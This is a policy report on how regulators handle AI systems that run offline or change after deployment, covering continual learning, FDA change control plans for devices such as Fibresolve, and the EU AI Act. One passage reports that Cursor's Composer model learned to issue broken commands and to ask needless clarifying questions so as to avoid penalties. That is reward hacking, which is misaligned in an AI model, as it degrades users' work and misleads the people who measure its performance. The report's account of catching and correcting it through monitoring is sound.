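# Regulating AI systems that run offline or change after deployment

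## Offline and adaptive AI systems, and the three kinds of regulatory tool

An offline AI system runs for some or all of its life without a connection through which its maker or a regulator could observe or correct it. An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after deployment, through new weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine a model's outputs), stored memory, revised instructions or updates. Ordinary product regulation suits neither kind of system well. A regulator that approves a car or a medical device usually assumes that the product will keep behaving as it did in the tests, which an adaptive system may not do. The regulator usually also assumes that someone will notice any fault and be able to fix it, which is harder when the system is offline.

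Running offline and adapting after deployment are separate properties. A chatbot in a data centre is connected but typically does not learn, because it runs on a frozen model, one whose weights do not change in use (regulators also write "locked" or "static"). A coding assistant whose maker retrains it several times a day on what its users do is connected and changing. Programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that open and close valves in chemical plants, follow fixed rules stored on the device, so they keep working when the network fails but do not adapt. An insulin pump that tunes itself to its wearer and seldom sends data to anyone would be both offline and adaptive.

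AI systems are often offline for only a matter of hours. In *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), published by the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the engineer Steve Yates points out that a 99.9% uptime guarantee, common among satellite providers, still permits about 8 hours and 46 minutes without a link each year. He describes an incident in 2023 at the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland, where driverless haul trucks lost contact with their central systems. During the outage, an excavator operator grounded his bucket and left his cab. The link returned while he was on his way back, and one of the trucks resumed work, reversed towards the excavator and struck it. The collision injured nobody. Even a system that learns nothing after deployment could have caused this collision when its link returned.

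### How behaviour changes after deployment

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for altering a trained model and sorts them by criteria that include what changes and how long the change lasts. Four broad ways to alter a model matter most for regulation.

The most familiar kind of change after deployment is an update from the developer. For example, a phone app behaves differently in the morning because its developer sent out a new version overnight. The developer decided on the change, could have tested it, and knows when it happened.

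Continual learning means updating a model's weights after its original training, with data from its use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, treats social media feeds that adjust to what their users linger over as the closest thing to a continually learning system already in wide use. In contrast, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

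A chatbot may still recall next week that its user is a vegetarian, if the product has stored a note in a separate database and retrieves it when it seems relevant. Stored memory can substantially change what a frozen model does. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran a customer-service agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) through 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Another version was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a rule for next time. It succeeded 1.6 times as often as the baseline, or 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct solution after each failure. The model's weights never changed. These multiples are probably generous, since the same tasks were repeated, the feedback was free of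 error, and the researchers work for a company that makes memory systems. Still, they show that a product's behaviour can change even after a regulator has confirmed that its model is frozen. Some agents go further and revise their own instructions.

Finally, the surroundings can change while the system stays the same. Drift means any change in a system's performance or behaviour over time, whether the system or its surroundings changed. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two forms caused by changes in the surroundings. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, as when a parking camera trained on summer pictures has to work in snow. In concept drift, the right answer itself changes. A message asking for a small parcel fee may have been genuine a few years ago but be a fraud today, and a spam filter with old weights will let it through. Software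 can often detect covariate shift by monitoring the inputs alone. Correcting concept drift typically requires new examples labelled with the correct answers, which are costly to collect and which an offline device cannot transmit. An offline device may therefore get worse over time even if its model is frozen.

### How far continual learning had reached products by late 2026

Updates, memory and drift are common in commercial software. Continual learning of weights is less common, and its prevalence affects how urgent the regulatory problem looks.

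The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. When a neural network adjusts its weights to learn something new, it tends to overwrite what it knew before. In December 2025, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. His paper *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) discusses what such a release would mean for regulation. Eleven months later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) started from much the same premise, that a language model is "trained once and frozen".

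Their experiment points to how that might change. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers on mathematics problems, and a limited number of test runs, but blocked every standard training method. The model wrote code that edited its weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, from about 57% to about 64%. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models of the same family did badly, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This is a laboratory result on one kind of problem, but each session behind the largest gains took only a few hours on a single graphics processor, and a regulator would have little chance of noticing work on that scale.

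The coding tool Cursor is the clearest commercial example of a system whose weights change through use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, and uses that signal to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it has not got significantly worse. The tutorial site Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026. For an earlier model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and gather the data for the next step. The learning happens on the maker's side, with tests before release, so it is both continual learning and a maker's update. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out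 new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that Microsoft moved in a similar direction in November 2026. It gave customers of its Foundry platform tools to retrain supported models on their own organisation's data, with each improvement serving as the baseline for the next.

Narrow industrial software is the other place where continual learning has arrived. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that the machine-vision firm MVTec has added a feature that adapts its software to changing production lines. Feuerriegel's *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations, and found cost-related indicators more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. A reduction that large suggests that factories will want continual learning.

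The picture is more mixed for general-purpose products. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups working on learning after deployment. It finds that products are already starting to use memory and revised instructions, usually with a person approving each change. It reports that regular weight updates are held back mainly because firms want to know that they can audit a change, undo it, and keep bad data out. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for the design of deployed assistants, argues that learning doesn't always require new weights, and that the model can look up recent facts and user preferences stored outside it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to continual learning is the loss of certification, more than the expense of computing, because every safety review and outside sign-off applies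 to one fixed set of weights. If that is right, the practice of certifying fixed models is slowing the spread of models that change. It would be unwise to count on this lasting, given the rewards the Bosch figures suggest.

### Scherer's account of the problem

Legal scholars saw the difficulty before most of these products existed. In the classic statement, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the attorney Matthew Scherer argued that AI is hard to regulate because its behaviour can be unforeseeable, people can lose control of it, and its development leaves few traces.

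Scherer's example of unforeseeable behaviour is C-Path, a program trained to predict the outlook of breast cancer patients from images of tissue. Its results showed that the supporting tissue around a tumour predicted survival better than the cancer cells did, contrary to medical opinion. Designers want results of this kind, so they deliberately build in the capacity for surprise, even though they cannot foresee the particular surprises. Systems that learn after sale are even harder to predict, because their behaviour depends partly on experiences that no designer can predict or control. He worried that courts might treat those experiences as a "superseding cause", which in negligence law is an intervening event significant enough to release the original wrongdoer from liability. The victim might then have nobody to sue.

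He distinguished a local loss of control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a general loss, where no human can. He listed several possible causes, including damaged equipment, a security breach, flawed programming, and machines that act faster than people can respond. He added that control over a system that learns may be hard to regain. He did not list a dropped connection, which is about the most common cause for mine trucks.

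His third difficulty concerns research and development. A twentieth-century regulator could find a nuclear plant or a chemical works because these need land, buildings and staff. AI development can be discreet (it needs little visible infrastructure), diffuse (contributors may live continents apart), discrete (separate teams build components without coordinating) and opaque (outsiders may be unable to see how the result works). These features make it hard to regulate a system before release and equally hard to work out afterwards whose contribution caused an injury.

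Scherer was nonetheless hopeful, because he expected the most significant advances to come from large companies, which have the money and computing power and are easy to find. He has largely been right about who builds the strongest models. Wilf-Townsend likewise regards the labs as ideal targets for regulation at present, because the people who understand the models best also determine what the models can do. But both arguments depend on the model staying roughly as the lab left it. If users' own activity changes the weights, control passes to people who know far less about the technology and are much harder to find, so Scherer's argument applies better to the development of AI than to its adaptation after release.

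### Three kinds of tool

Regulators have three broad ways to deal with a product that may go wrong after deployment, and each depends on a different condition. They can require someone to monitor the product and intervene, require limits built into it, or decide who pays when it causes harm.

Oversight and correction means watching a deployed system and then updating, restricting, recalling or stopping it. Information about the system's behaviour must reach someone who can interpret it and act on it in time. Nobody needs to have predicted the fault, which is the great advantage of this tool where behaviour is unpredictable. For example, the training process for the coding model Composer originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it drifted towards asking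 users clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because code it had not written could not count against it. Jackson and colleagues caught the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. They could do so because the company collected users' reactions in its own data systems and could release a corrected version within hours. A truck in a mine without a signal can neither send back such data nor receive a quick update. Oversight also has drawbacks where it does work. Wilf-Townsend notes that continuously watching each user's individually altered model would raise real privacy concerns. Some regulators try to do part of the job earlier, as when the US Food and Drug Administration approves a list of future changes together with a medical device, under a predetermined change control plan.

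An embedded constraint is a limit inside the system or its hardware that works without anyone watching. The template is the programmable logic controller, which applies its safety rules at the valve without waiting for approval from a distant server. NSPE's article calls for the same arrangement in industrial AI, with rules enforced and decisions logged on the spot. For an embedded constraint to work, someone must have foreseen the danger and expressed it as something the device can measure, such as a temperature, a speed or a dose. Yates concedes that AI increasingly makes decisions beyond those the old safety interlocks covered. In adaptive systems, later learning may also erode a safeguard that consists of trained behaviour in the model. A limit outside the part that learns is safer in this respect, although it will usually be cruder.

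Liability rules decide who pays for harm after it has happened. They require no connection to the device and, where the law doesn't make foreseeability a condition of liability, no prediction of the particular fault. But the victim must be able to trace a defendant who has the money to pay. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that carefully prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software firm that retrains the model for the insurance trade, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually and unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent could hardly have understood the change, and the developer, which did understand the risk, no longer controlled the model. Some users will be hard to detect, and others will be "judgment proof", meaning too poor to pay a court award. Liability may also encourage care beforehand where the defendant is known and able to pay.

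### A worked example: 10,000 insulin pumps

In a hypothetical example, a company sells 10,000 insulin pumps. Each pump uses its wearer's blood sugar readings to adapt its dosing to that person, and sends the company a report every 30 days.

Monthly reporting delays oversight. A fault that arises at a random moment between two reports goes unseen by the company for 15 days on average, half the 30-day interval. Weekly reports would cut this to three and a half days. If 20 pumps develop faults in a year, monthly reporting means a total of about 300 days of faulty dosing that the company doesn't know about. Repairs can take longer still. If a pump accepts new software only when it connects to send its report, and the company needs even a day to prepare a correction, the correction has to wait for the next connection. The average time from fault to repair is then 45 days, so telephoning the wearer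 would be quicker.

Faults can be harder to detect because the pumps adapt. If all 10,000 ran the same frozen model, and their reporting days were spread evenly over the month, about 333 reports would arrive each day. A defect common to every pump would show up in the first reports, and the company could warn everyone. When each pump has learned from a different person, a fault may exist in only one pump. The other 9,999 reports then contain no sign of it, so the size of the fleet gives that wearer very little protection.

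The pump could also have a dose cap, a hardware limit that the learning software cannot alter. The cap works immediately, at any hour, with or without a connection, but it prevents only large overdoses. If some adults need 20 units at a time, a cap common to all the pumps cannot be lower than 20. A child whose normal dose is 2 units could then receive ten times that amount without triggering it. The company could set a tighter cap for each wearer, but this might block the adjustments people bought the pump for. The cap does nothing if the pump learns to give too little insulin, which is also dangerous. A minimum dose would not solve that problem, because the right dose may be zero when blood sugar is already low.

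Liability applies after someone has been hurt. The injured wearer has to show that the pump caused the harm, rather than an illness or a missed meal. The evidence may be poor, because a pump that kept adapting may have overwritten the settings it had that day. The company may also argue that the pump learned this behaviour from the wearer's own readings, which would be an example of Scherer's superseding cause. If ten wearers still win 2 million dollars each, but the company has only 5 million dollars and no insurance, they will recover a quarter of their awards.

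## Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most regulators in adapting product approval to software that changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make to a device after sale and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Much of the oversight then happens before any patient encounters the new version.

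### Why the ordinary rule suits software badly

Ordinarily, a US manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in what the device is for. The FDA (2025) restated this rule in a letter to Imvaria, the maker of Fibresolve, a program that reads lung scans. The rule's examples are changes in design, material, chemical composition, energy source and manufacturing process. Every few years, a catheter maker might have to decide whether a change requires a new submission.

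Companies that train software on patient data usually improve it by retraining the model. An update large enough to help patients is also likely to be large enough to count as significant, and so to need a review that takes months. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The median review took 151 days on the 510(k) route, for products substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and 372 days on the De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

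When each FDA review takes 151 days, a company that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready two months before the FDA cleared the last one. It would probably save its improvements for an occasional large update, and in the meantime patients would get a model that the company already knew how to improve. If hospitals replace their scanners and the model's accuracy falls, a retrained version that restores it may also have to wait for review.

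### How the US came to approve changes in advance

The FDA introduced the idea of a change control plan in a 2019 discussion paper, according to Healthcare Dive. It let manufacturers include plans in their submissions for some time before it had explicit legal authority to do so, Al-Faruque reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026). Congress granted that authority in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission. The device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

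Section 515C took effect without further rule-making, so manufacturers could use it before the FDA finished its guidance. The agency published a draft in April 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, then reissued the final text in August 2025. As Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the reissued guidance covers all three main routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

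The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan has legal consequences. If Imvaria made an unlisted change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and did not submit it, Fibresolve would legally count as adulterated and misbranded.

The EU AI Act has a comparable exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also supports predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* says that the UK's 2002 device regulations do not yet provide for them. The National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA on new rules, made its recommendations in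 September 2026.

### What a plan contains

In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, published a shared description of these plans, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It divides a plan into a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment. The document has no legal force, and some countries do not accept such plans.

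The description of changes lists each intended change, gives the reason for it and sets its boundaries. Every change must stay within the device's original purpose. Fibresolve's plan permits a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function, as long as the program still uses the scan. Imvaria could therefore retrain Fibresolve on scans from more hospitals, but could not change it to detect lung cancer.

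The change plan, which the FDA calls a modification protocol, specifies the data, statistical methods and pass marks for testing each change. The manufacturer has to check the functions it meant to improve and also those it might have damaged by accident. IMDRF wants the pass marks to be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and the manufacturer must set them beforehand. Otherwise, it could look at the results and then choose the measure on which the new version did best. The plan also sets out how an update will reach users and what the company will tell them about it.

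The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, since two changes that are harmless separately may interact badly. Judging by the public summary of Fibresolve's plan, its assessment added little to the change plan. The entries for the three permitted changes are almost identical. In each, the risk is a loss of clinical performance or generalisability, and the main remedy is checks on the test dataset.

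Manufacturers must also say whether each change will be automatic or manual. Software makes an automatic change by itself, while a manual change needs a person at the manufacturer or the hospital to supply input, review the result or make a decision. Fibresolve's update was manual, because engineers built a new version and tested it before release. A program that retrained itself every night on the day's scans would change automatically.

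IMDRF distinguishes global changes, which are the same in every copy of a device, from local changes, which adapt a copy to one hospital or even one patient. A local change might greatly benefit a hospital with an unusual scanner, but it leaves the manufacturer with several versions to monitor, and a later global update may interfere with the local adjustments. IMDRF warns that some jurisdictions may not allow local changes.

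If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the existing version in use without the change. Lowering the pass mark would usually require a new authorisation, because it revises the plan. The manufacturer may well test another version instead, and repeated attempts make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass by luck. If each unacceptable version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is about 40%.

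### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is a program that analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 related diseases, and when scans are inconclusive they may turn to a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. Hospitals send their scans to the company's cloud system, so a new version can reach every hospital at once.

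The FDA authorised the original version in 2024 with evident reservations. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Fibresolve flagged 41% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and left 87% of those without it unflagged (its specificity). A panel of five experts, working without biopsy results, had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 96%.

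Imvaria aimed to beat a fixed 80% for specificity and to at least match the panel's sensitivity. The FDA objected that each choice of comparison favoured the device. The panel was very cautious, which made its sensitivity easy to match but would have made its specificity hard to match. The FDA concluded that the device offered a "small probable benefit" with a high level of uncertainty. It also required a study once the device was on sale, partly because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment.

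According to the FDA's database, the agency received Imvaria's application for a change control plan on 30 June 2025 and cleared it 130 days later, on 7 November. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as part of the original authorisation. The FDA's records contradict this, since the original decision doesn't mention a plan and the agency treated it as an addition in the 2025 clearance.

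Their paper, whose co-authors include Imvaria's chief executive, reports the first update. Version 2 combines the old model with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). When that information is missing, the program uses version 1. The update used two of the plan's permissions, one for new architecture and one for extra inputs.

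To pass, version 2 had to achieve a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that the test had to rule out, with reasonable statistical confidence, a loss of more than 10 percentage points on either measure.

Imvaria ran both versions on the same 300 patients as before. Each version flagged 63 scans, but 37 of version 2's flags were correct, compared with 34 of version 1's. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. Version 2 passed comfortably, although it may be no better than version 1. On the 137 thin-slice scans, the type Imvaria intends the program for, version 2 correctly flagged one more patient than version 1.

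Under the plan, a modest improvement could reach patients without another review, as the FDA intended. Reviewing the plan itself took 130 days, not much less than the median 510(k) review in 2024, so the company saves time mainly on later updates.

The pass marks were also fairly lenient. If the company compares each version only with the one before, small losses could add up over several updates while each stays within the margin. The fixed minimum scores limit this, but a program that started at 41% sensitivity could still fall to 30%, a loss of about a quarter. The minimum for specificity is the same 80% that formed half of the comparison the FDA had criticised, so reusing the original submission's tests also carried over their weaknesses.

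The choice of patients is the more serious limitation. Using the same 300 people made the comparison precise, because any difference had to come from the software. But it could not show how either version performs on modern scanners, which was the FDA's main concern.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them (5.4%). Almarie and colleagues found a much higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

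These figures cannot both be right if they count the same thing. If 28 of the 43 plans came from 2024, only 15 came from the other two years. Yet *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers the period up to April 2026, found that the FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025 alone. It found 34 such devices in total, which leaves at most 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 that Almarie and colleagues counted in 2024.

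Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summary of each device and noted whether it mentioned a plan. Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases, which record whether the agency authorised one. The two sources often disagree, and the radiology review had to resolve conflicts for 9 of its 34 devices. The 5.4% figure is probably closer to the true rate of authorised plans because the radiology counts fit it better, but missing database entries could make it somewhat too low. Even on the higher figure, five out of six devices had no plan.

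Dabek and colleagues suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified, as Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Some may be among the drawbacks IMDRF lists: a plan takes extra time and money to prepare, may delay the launch, and needs a new authorisation if the company changes its mind. These drawbacks come early, while the company benefits only if it later makes several updates of the kind it predicted, so a small firm with one product may reasonably decide to wait.

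A change control plan lets a device keep its authorisation through a retraining, but most manufacturers still do without one. This low uptake also bears on the argument in *In-Cell Learning* that the loss of certification is the main obstacle to continual learning. Certification may be a real obstacle, but removing part of that obstacle has not yet produced many devices that change often.

### Whether any authorised device learns by itself

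Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that all AI devices on the US market were locked. No authorised device that retrains its own model in use seems to have been reported since then, although the FDA's public summaries give too little detail to rule one out. The radiology review found that most permitted changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. A manufacturer can make all of these changes in-house and then lock the model again. A plan does not by itself allow more than that. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an authorised plan is no "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

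Some insulin pumps come close to learning in use. The iLet, a Beta Bionics pump that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with little more than the wearer's weight and then keeps adjusting its doses to that person's glucose readings. It adapts in the broad sense that its settings change, but it has no model that rewrites its own weights. The method for adjusting the settings stays fixed, so the company could test it before sale.

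In principle a plan could cover a device that learns automatically and locally, since IMDRF's account provides for both kinds of change, but it would be difficult to get enough evidence at each site. If a hospital confirms 20 cases of pulmonary fibrosis in a year and its own version of a program has caught eight of them, the measured sensitivity is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The hospital could not tell whether sensitivity had fallen by 10 percentage points, the margin Imvaria had to meet. Pooling data from many hospitals would help if they all used the same version, but local learning gives each hospital a different one.

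An offline device would also have to store the test cases and the pass mark, run the test itself and reject any of its own updates that failed. The pass mark would then work as an embedded constraint, but it would be only as good as the stored test cases, which would become less representative each year.

### Continuous monitoring as the alternative

Babic, Gerke and colleagues questioned the emphasis on approving changes in advance as soon as the FDA proposed it. Their article *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019) describes an "update problem": a regulator can authorise only the version it tested, which blocks improvements, or authorise an algorithm that may turn into something it never tested. They argued that regulators should focus less on planning for future changes and more on continuously monitoring and assessing risk. In their view, much of the danger comes from concept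 drift, covariate shift and instability (small differences between patients producing very different outputs), all of which also affect locked models.

Fibresolve illustrates this point. Scanners have changed since the test scans were taken, which may cause covariate shift. The expert guidelines for diagnosing the disease without a biopsy now accept a broader range of scan patterns, so some patients might get a different diagnosis today from the one in the test data, which would be concept drift. Imvaria could test many updates on its 300 old cases without detecting either problem. The study that the FDA requires after the device goes on sale addresses this gap, but it is separate from the change control plan.

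Recalls offer some further support. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, though that share may be inflated because many of the devices were too new to have had a later recall. Still, early failures in devices that were not learning suggest that the original tests missed problems that a plan for future updates would not have found either. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA accepts that static tests are not designed to predict how a device behaves in real clinical use.

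However, monitoring depends on finding out whether the device was right, which can take a long time in medicine. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, and surgical tissue samples supported nearly 95% of the diagnoses. If the company released a faulty update, it would typically wait seven months to learn whether a given result was wrong. It would learn even less about patients who never had a biopsy because the program's result seemed conclusive. Testing an update on patients whose diagnosis is already certain avoids the delay, which is a strong reason to keep approval in advance for diseases that take this long to confirm. Regulators can rely much more on monitoring when results can be checked within hours, as with a prediction of low blood sugar.

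Monitoring every device closely would also be expensive. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes concentrating on devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm to patients, and leaving the rest to existing general safety processes. This seems a sensible way to allocate effort, although a regulator may not know which devices are unpredictable until someone has monitored them.

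Approval in advance covers only the changes that a manufacturer chooses to make, so it does not cover drift. A regulator therefore needs monitoring even if it has authorised an excellent plan, and product liability can complement both by covering harm that they fail to prevent. IMDRF partly accepts this, since it wants manufacturers to monitor the cumulative effect of their changes. But the radiology review found no continuous performance monitoring in the public summaries of authorised plans, and no drift threshold that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may describe such arrangements in confidential documents. If they do not have them, the plans make it easier to release a repair but do not make the manufacturer more likely to notice that one is needed.

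### Devices that generate text and images

Generative AI makes it harder to set a pass mark. Fibresolve has two possible outputs, so a company can count how often each is correct. A program that drafts radiology reports can produce an unlimited number of sentences, many of them acceptable and some subtly wrong. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on the problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the FDA's paper, on subjects that include risk assessment, monitoring after sale and AI agents.

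For testing before sale, the paper suggests assessing a device's competency much as clinicians are credentialed, as Eglovitch describes in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The comparison has some merit, since a hospital relies on examinations, a record of supervised work and the power to withdraw permission rather than approving every sentence a doctor might say. But a sample of tasks is weaker evidence of a generative model's competence, because the model may fail when the same case is described in different words, which a doctor who passes an examination can usually handle.

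Many generative devices also run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model built by another company. If that company updates its model, the device may change even though its manufacturer did nothing. The manufacturer cannot list a change in its plan without knowing about it. To avoid this problem, the manufacturer could use a fixed version of the foundation model and treat any move to a newer version as a separate change, with a test and a pass mark. The FDA is also considering monitoring that extends to the underlying model, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

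In a discussion paper, the FDA has suggested a voluntary scheme in which foundation model developers would give it confidential information to consult when reviewing devices. The device manufacturer would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), even though it may know little about how the model works or when it will next change. The paper is not even draft guidance, and the FDA deliberately left open whether it has the legal authority to adopt the paper's approaches. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

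## The EU AI Act: when a changed system counts as a new one

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has one general rule about changes to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or monitor hospital patients. A system keeps its approval after a change if its provider, the firm that puts it on the market, foresaw and assessed that change before sale. If an unforeseen change affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose, the system legally becomes a new one and needs a new assessment. The rule will not apply before December 2027, so lawyers and researchers have had to interpret it from the text and hypothetical cases.

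### The rule and its exemption for learning

The Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the current text). Because of the word "may", a frozen model also counts as an AI system. Adaptiveness alone brings no extra duties. The heavier duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess it. It is also usually high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

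Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Under this wording, even a large change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it in the assessment.

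Under *Recital 128*, as published by the European Commission, the changed system "should be considered to be a new AI system" and assessed again. The recital gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It also applies to any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". Recitals explain a law and cannot override its articles, but the difference leaves a cautious provider unsure whether a possible effect on compliance is enough to require a new assessment.

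Under Article 43(4) and the same recital, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Daniel Schnurr interprets this exemption as covering learning from users' behaviour, as long as the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider can't list in advance the weights that a learning system will end up with, but it can fix the learning method, the data the system may learn from, and the lowest performance it will tolerate. The exemption probably has to work through limits like these, which need to be measurable.

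Without this exemption, a recruitment tool that got new weights every five hours, as the coding model Composer does, could need roughly 1,750 new conformity assessments a year, which would be unworkable.

The exemption resembles the change control plans for US medical devices, but the FDA reviews each of those plans. Under the AI Act, the providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the vendor of a recruitment tool writes the list of permitted changes and also decides whether it is acceptable. National authorities can inspect the documents later. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, and that a broad definition spares them or their customers a reassessment later. Vendors without an outside reviewer therefore have a strong incentive to define it broadly.

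The new assessment after a substantial change may not require repeating every test. The EU's general guide to product rules, known as the Blue Guide, lets a manufacturer reuse tests on aspects that the change did not affect. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider has to supply information and technical access.

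### Dates, scope and missing guidance

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. By October, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

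Systems on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. The exemption is understandable, but it gives owners a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A utility with an ageing AI controller might put off a major repair because it would bring the whole system under the Act.

Many offline systems will fall outside these rules anyway. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same position, to avoid overlapping rules. The change covers a lot of equipment that works where connections are poor. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has its own,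 similar definition of substantial modification.

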